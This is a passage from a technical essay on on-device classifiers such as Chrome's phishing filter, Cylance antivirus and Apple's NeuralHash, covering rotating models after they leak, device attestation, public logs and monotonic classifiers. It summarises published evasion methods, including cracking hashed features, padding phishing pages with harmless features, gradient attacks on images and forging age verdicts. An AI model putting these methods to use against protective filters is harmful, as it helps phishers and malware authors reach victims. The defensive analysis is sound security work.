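Google has also sampled sites on its trusted lists. These sites can still be dangerous because criminals sometimes break into respectable websites. Chromium's *Create an experiment to send Protego sampled reports* set up sampled reports from one list. For another, the browser can run its local classifier on a random share of the pages, which reveals nothing to Google unless the classifier flags something. In July 2025, Chromium left pages on this second list eligible for a local check one time in 20. The 2026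 code does so one time in 10,000. The change saves computation and probably avoids false alarms, but it also makes a hijacked site on the list much less likely to get a local check.

### What escalation reveals about the user

Every way of sending pages to the server reduces users' privacy, and random sampling catches little phishing for the privacy lost. If one in 10,000 pages that pass the filter is phishing, a random sample sends the server an average of 9,999 innocent pages for each phishing page. A trigger such as a keyboard lock selects much more suspicious pages.

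The privacy harm of a false alarm also depends on what the report contains. According to Chromium, a basic phishing report contains the page's address, without any parameters that follow it, and numerical features of the page. Google warns that some reports under Standard protection may include the full address. With Enhanced protection, Chrome adds the chain of pages that led the user there and, if the user is signed in, a token that ties the report to their Google account. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that the password check sent Google the address of the current page and a list of other sites for which the user had saved the same password.

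Occasional random checks of web pages seem reasonable for people who have agreed to them, because many pages look the same to everyone. Such checks are much less suitable for private photos. If 1% of photos were sampled, someone who takes 3,000 a year would send 30 of them to the company. Someone uploading 30 altered abuse images would still have a 74% chance of avoiding any check, and could raise it to 100% by disabling the sampling on their phone.

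### When the owner forges the verdict

People generally want their browser to warn them about phishing, so they have little reason to sabotage it. Some users do have a reason to defeat an on-device age check. Suppose an app estimates age from a selfie, keeps the picture on the phone for privacy and sends the server only "adult" or "minor". A teenager who wants to get in controls the phone and, with enough technical skill, can make the app send "adult" without running the model.

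This attack doesn't need the weights, and making the model more robust doesn't prevent it, because the attacker never has to fool the model. Requiring more detail in the report, such as face measurements, helps only until an attacker learns what a plausible report looks like. As with Apple's landmark search, the server can't recompute the answer without the picture.

Device attestation makes forgery harder. It uses a signing key that stays inside protected hardware. A typical check has four steps:

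1. The server sends the phone a new random number.
2. The app runs the model and produces a verdict.
3. The protected hardware, or a service run by the phone's manufacturer, vouches for the app and the phone's software. The app's reply ties this statement to the random number and the verdict.
4. The server verifies the signatures and rejects the reply if the app isn't genuine, the phone's software has been tampered with or the random number is old.

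A forger can no longer write a message on a laptop or resend an old one. They need a real phone that passes the attestation check, and the server can limit how many accounts each phone may verify. Someone who takes control of the phone without the attestation system detecting it can still change the verdict before the app sends it. The protection therefore depends on the phone's own security, but it makes bulk forgery much harder.

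Attestation verifies the software but not the camera's input, so an unmodified app may be receiving images of an older sibling, a photograph or a screen. Even with attestation, an attacker can use leaked weights to prepare a picture that the model will misclassify as an adult. A vendor therefore needs both attestation, to stop forged messages, and a robust model with a liveness check, to deal with false pictures.

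Device attestation also excludes some honest people, because anyone who has replaced their phone's operating system may fail the check. And it gives the companies that run attestation services some control over which software people can use. A service should offer the people it excludes another way to prove their age, but attackers can use that too.

Forged reports can also harm other people. A dishonest business could modify a browser to report a competitor's site as a scam, hoping that Google will block it for everyone. This would work better the more Safe Browsing relies on browser reports. Google can visit the site itself, but if its crawler finds a harmless page, either the report is false or the site is cloaking, which means showing the crawler a different page from the one users see. Similar reports from many unrelated accounts make cloaking more likely. Attestation would make it harder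 to fake that many reports, but a genuine browser can still display a page that its owner has altered with an extension.

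## Case reports: how vendors updated models that had been reverse-engineered

A vendor first has to find out that someone has reverse-engineered its model, then work out what to change and get the update onto people's devices, whereas a researcher testing rotation in a laboratory decides when to replace the model. Three of the few well-documented cases involve Google, the antivirus company Cylance and Apple. Cylance responded within days, while the first documented changes at Google and Apple came years later.

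### Chrome's phishing filter

In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, took apart the phishing filter in Chrome 45. It consisted of 2,130 scoring rules. Each had a weight, and all but the first had between one and four features of a web page, such as a phrase in the text or part of the address. With *W*ᵢ for the weight of rule *i* and *V*ᵢⱼ for the values of its features, each between 0 and 1, the filter computed

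$$L = \sum_i W_i \prod_j V_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^L}{1+e^L}$$

and asked Google about any page that scored at least 0.5.

The weights sat unencrypted in the browser's memory. Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their cryptographic hashes. These can't be reversed directly, but an attacker can guess a phrase, hash it and check whether the result is on the list. The researchers did this with collections of web addresses, text in seven languages and brute force, and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features in about a day of computing. That gave them 1,807 rules (84.8%) in full and parts of another 196.

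They then altered 100 real phishing pages, either by adding features with negative weights or by removing features that raised the score. Both methods got all 100 pages past the filter, and two to four additions per page were usually enough. One imitation of a bank's login page started with a score of 0.9986, or an *L* of about 6.6. Adding six harmless phrases lowered the score to 0.2784, or an *L* of about −1.0, so each phrase reduced *L* by about 1.25 on average.

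The paper doesn't mention a warning to Google or a reply. Pourmohamad and colleagues later found that the threshold was fixed in the browser's code until September 2020, when Google began sending it from the server with the model. Google raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, lowered it to 0.2, and later returned it to 0.5. In February 2021 the researchers told the Chrome team how little phishing the filter caught. The team agreed and said it was working on improvements, but the problems were still there in July. By 2022 Google had added a model that examines a page's appearance, and by April 2023 results had clearly improved. Google could send browsers a new model at any time, but building a better one evidently took much longer.

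Some of the 2016 researchers returned to the filter seven years later. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues found that the old technique still worked on the rule-based part. Google may have changed the weights many times by then, but harmless features could still cancel out suspicious ones.

The researchers also attacked the new image model, which shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 pixels square and gives it one score for being harmless and one for each of 18 kinds of phishing. Google had hashed the names of the 18 kinds, but the attack worked without them. The researchers copied the model from the computer's memory and converted it into a format that supports gradients. They then altered 135 real phishing pages that the model had detected, and all of them got past it. Each page took 10.7 minutes on average, without a graphics card. The researchers also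 asked 23 computer science students to look for altered areas. The students found them in 34% of the altered pages and reported them in 33% of the untouched ones.

Miao and colleagues then retrained the model on 50 of the altered pages, and it detected all 85 of the others. They advise Google not to keep the same weights for long. Their test is the closest anyone has come to testing rotation on a deployed filter, because they had built those 85 pages against the old weights, and it suggests that a new version can stop existing attacks. But they didn't attack the retrained model using its own weights, and they don't say how many legitimate pages it flagged. A phisher who already had the attack program could probably make a new page in about ten minutes.

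### Cylance's antivirus model

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a trained model to score files on the customer's computer. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that it had reverse-engineered the product and found a strong bias in favour of one popular video game. Skylight added text from the game to malicious files without changing what the files did. All ten leading malware programs for May 2019 then got past the detector, as did most of a larger sample of 384.

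Within days Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, said it had fixed the fault in its cloud scoring and would soon send new software to customers' computers. It disputed Skylight's description of the attack as a universal bypass. It said that the software now looked for signs that someone had manipulated a file's features, that the model guarded against a few features gaining too much influence, and that the features easiest to manipulate had been removed. Removing features does more than changing the model's weights, because the attacker can no longer use those features at all.

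Cylance responded much faster than Google or Apple, perhaps because the attack was public and its customers were paying for protection from such attacks. But nobody seems to have published an independent re-test, so it is unclear how well the repair worked.

### NeuralHash after the extraction

Apple was still shipping NeuralHash in December 2022, 16 months after it was extracted. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took their copy from an iPhone running firmware 16.2, which Apple released that month. They converted it with the tool that Ygvar had published in 2021 and treat it as the same function. They don't report comparing the weights with the 2021 copy, but Apple most likely hadn't changed them. It had little reason to update the model, because it cancelled the photo-scanning plan in December 2022.

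The unexplained new model appeared on Macs around the end of 2023, more than two years after the extraction. It may have had nothing to do with the leak, since its lower numerical precision could have been meant to save memory or time. The lack of published reverse-engineering is weak evidence that the replacement set attackers back, because Macs contain the model files and public software can already run them to compute hashes. A hash with no disclosed use also probably doesn't attract many attackers.

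The replacement didn't cure the accidental matches between faces, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel record no further change since Apple confirmed their results.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

These case reports can't show whether replacing a leaked model has worked many times or hardly ever, because successes would probably go unreported. Researchers publish attacks that work. A vendor whose replacement model stops the attacks has little reason to announce it, since that would also reveal the leak, and criminals don't publish reports when their tools stop working.

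A vendor could measure an update's effect on attacks by keeping samples of attacks on the old version, counting how many the new version catches, and recording how long it takes for attacks on the new version to appear. Google already collects some of the data it would need, because Chrome's code records whether each new phishing model loaded correctly and how long it took to arrive. Google can use those records to measure how fast an update reaches users, but not how fast phishers respond to it.

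### How Chrome and Apple deliver a new model

Chrome fetches its phishing models separately from new versions of the browser. Chromium's design document describes a check when the browser starts and periodic checks afterwards. In newer code, Chromium (2023) handles an update as follows:

1. The browser registers for the phishing model with a delivery service that Google also uses for other Chrome models.
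2. When a new model arrives, the browser checks that the file is well formed.
3. It discards the old thresholds and loads the new ones, which can differ between Standard and Enhanced protection.
4. It passes the new model to the processes that display web pages.

The server can also send an intentionally empty model to signal that the one on disk is bad. The browser then removes the stored model and signals the page processes to do the same. Google can withdraw one supporting model, which converts page images into lists of numbers, without disabling the rest. If it withdraws the main model, Chrome has no local phishing score until a replacement arrives.

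For photo matching, Apple promised to ship and update NeuralHash, the match threshold, the matching code and the encrypted list of hashes only as part of the signed operating system. It made the same promise for the nudity classifier in Messages.

| | Chrome's phishing models | Apple's photo-matching plan |
|---|---|---|
| How a new version arrives | Separate download | Operating-system update |
| How the vendor withdraws a bad version | Server sends an empty model | Operating-system update |
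| Whether everyone has the same version | The loading code doesn't check | Apple promised one version worldwide |
| What users could compare | – | Published fingerprint of the list, and the threshold |

Cylance could fix its product's cloud scoring at once, but the fix for customers' computers had to wait for new software.

### The conflict between rotation and verification

Apple's rule was meant to stop the company, or a government pressuring it, from searching one person's photos for something else. The threat-model document assumes that innocent pictures could get onto the list through a mistake or coercion. With the same signed software everywhere, anyone targeting one dissident would have to add the entry to every iPhone that supported the feature, which would be much harder to hide.

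Frequent updates make that kind of inspection harder, and per-device variation makes it harder still. If every phone runs a different model, an expert who has examined one phone can't vouch for the others. If all phones share a model that changes daily, it may still be out of date before an outside expert finishes examining it.

But a vendor that can't update quickly is also slow to fix serious faults. Under Apple's rule, replacing NeuralHash after the first forced matches would have required a new operating-system release and a new set of hashes from the child-safety organisations. People who put off the update would have kept the old version. The second hash, on Apple's servers, was the easiest part of the system to replace, but outsiders couldn't inspect it.

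The two companies' choices also fit what their models could do. Chrome's local score only leads to a request to Google, so a secretly altered model could do limited harm. Still, a government trying to steal a journalist's password might want Google to remove the filter from the journalist's laptop. Apple's matches could have led to a police report, which makes the argument for giving every user the same version much stronger.

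Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want companies to publish the design of their perceptual hashes and how they test them. They point out that companies can't keep the design secret anyway if the scanning runs on users' devices. This answers the objection that openness helps attackers, because attackers will have the model regardless. The remaining objection is that a stable model gives attackers more time to study it.

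For many models, that extra time probably matters less than it seems. As the earlier rotation example showed, changing the model every three days hardly hinders an attacker who can rebuild an attack in an hour. A vendor facing such an attacker loses almost no protection by releasing models less often. It does lose the ability to fix mistakes quickly, so it needs an emergency procedure more than a fast schedule.

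### Fingerprints, audits and public logs

According to MacRumors, Apple planned to publish the list's fingerprint in a support document for each version of the operating system. But if Apple built a special version for one person, that version could display the expected fingerprint while using another list. Apple responded that security researchers could inspect the code that calculates the fingerprint, but they would be inspecting the public version rather than the one on the target's device.

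The fingerprint also doesn't reveal what is on an encrypted list, so Apple proposed an audit. Each child-safety organisation would give the auditor a statement identifying the full list it had sent to Apple, without revealing any hashes. Apple would then prove, in a secure room on its campus, that the list on phones contained only entries the organisations had in common.

A public log could allow faster updates without giving up this kind of checking. It works like this:

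1. The vendor adds the fingerprint of each new model to a public list from which it can't delete anything.
2. The log hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, stands for the whole list.
3. Each update comes with the few hashes needed to get from its own fingerprint to the root. The phone repeats the calculation and refuses the update if the result is wrong.
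4. Independent organisations sign the root, so that the vendor can't show one person a different log.

The phone runs the check before installing the new version, so a special version can't fake the result. The proofs are also small. For a log of *n* versions, each proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes of 32 bytes each, which is 10 hashes for a thousand versions and 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, for ten million. Apple has used a log of this kind since 2024 for the server software behind some of its AI features, and its devices send data only to servers running listed software.

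A log shows only that a model is public, so experts still have to check whether it is harmless. If a new version comes out every day, they may find a bad one only after it has done damage. A vendor could set different waiting periods depending on what a change can do. It could withdraw a model immediately, as long as it did so for everyone, because a withdrawn model can't cause anyone to be accused. It might also release a new phishing model immediately, but hold a change that could lead to a police report for several weeks of inspection.

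Per-device variation is harder to reconcile with verification, because nobody could inspect ten million models even if a log held all their fingerprints. The vendor could instead publish the original model and the recipe for each variant, so that every phone could check its own copy. But attackers would then have the original too, which would remove much of the protection that variation gives.

Shipping ten or twenty variants would be a better compromise. It would give nearly all the benefit against an attacker who has only one copy, and experts could inspect every variant. To stop the vendor from choosing which variant each phone gets, the phone could select one by combining its serial number with a random number that an independent body publishes after the models are in the log. An attacker could still collect the whole set, so this would mainly slow down people who don't try to.

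### Classifiers that harmless additions can't fool

The attacks on Chrome's rules and on Cylance used the same weakness: adding harmless material made a bad page or file look safer. New weights don't remove this weakness if some features still lower the score. A monotonic classifier does remove it, because adding a feature can never lower its score. If *x*′ contains everything in *x* and possibly more, then

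$$f(x) \le f(x')$$

The simplest way to stop attackers from evading a filter like Chrome's by adding harmless text is to ban negative weights on features. Suppose a page starts at −1 and gets 3 points for a login form and 2 for using a bank's name on an unrelated address. Its total is 4, so the filter flags it. If the attacker adds three harmless phrases with weights of −2 each, the total falls to −2 and the page passes. Without negative weights, nothing the attacker adds can lower the total. The starting value can still be negative because the attacker can't change it.

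Miao and colleagues report that the features Chrome extracts include the share of a page's links that use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. Adding links can lower this share, so a monotonic filter would have to use counts instead.

The drawback is that the classifier can't use reassuring evidence to clear an innocent file. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues measured the effect on more than a million programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Their monotonic classifier caught 62% of malware newer than its training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% compared with an unrestricted one. The loss is substantial, but the unrestricted classifier's higher score holds only if malware authors don't pad their files. Microsoft reported in 2019 that it had been using monotonic models alongside other models in the cloud part of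 its Defender antivirus since late 2018.

A monotonic filter alone wouldn't have protected Chrome, because monotonicity doesn't stop attackers from removing suspicious features. Liang and colleagues also got all 100 pages past the filter this way, removing at most five features per page. Removal is often harder with malware, since taking out the wrong part can break the program, whereas a phisher can usually reword a page. Monotonicity may also make it easier to get another person's file falsely flagged, since someone who can add suspicious material to the file can raise its score, and harmless content can't lower it again.

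Banning negative weights also doesn't carry over easily to images. Changing a pixel replaces one value with another instead of adding something, so the ban wouldn't protect NeuralHash or Chrome's screenshot model.
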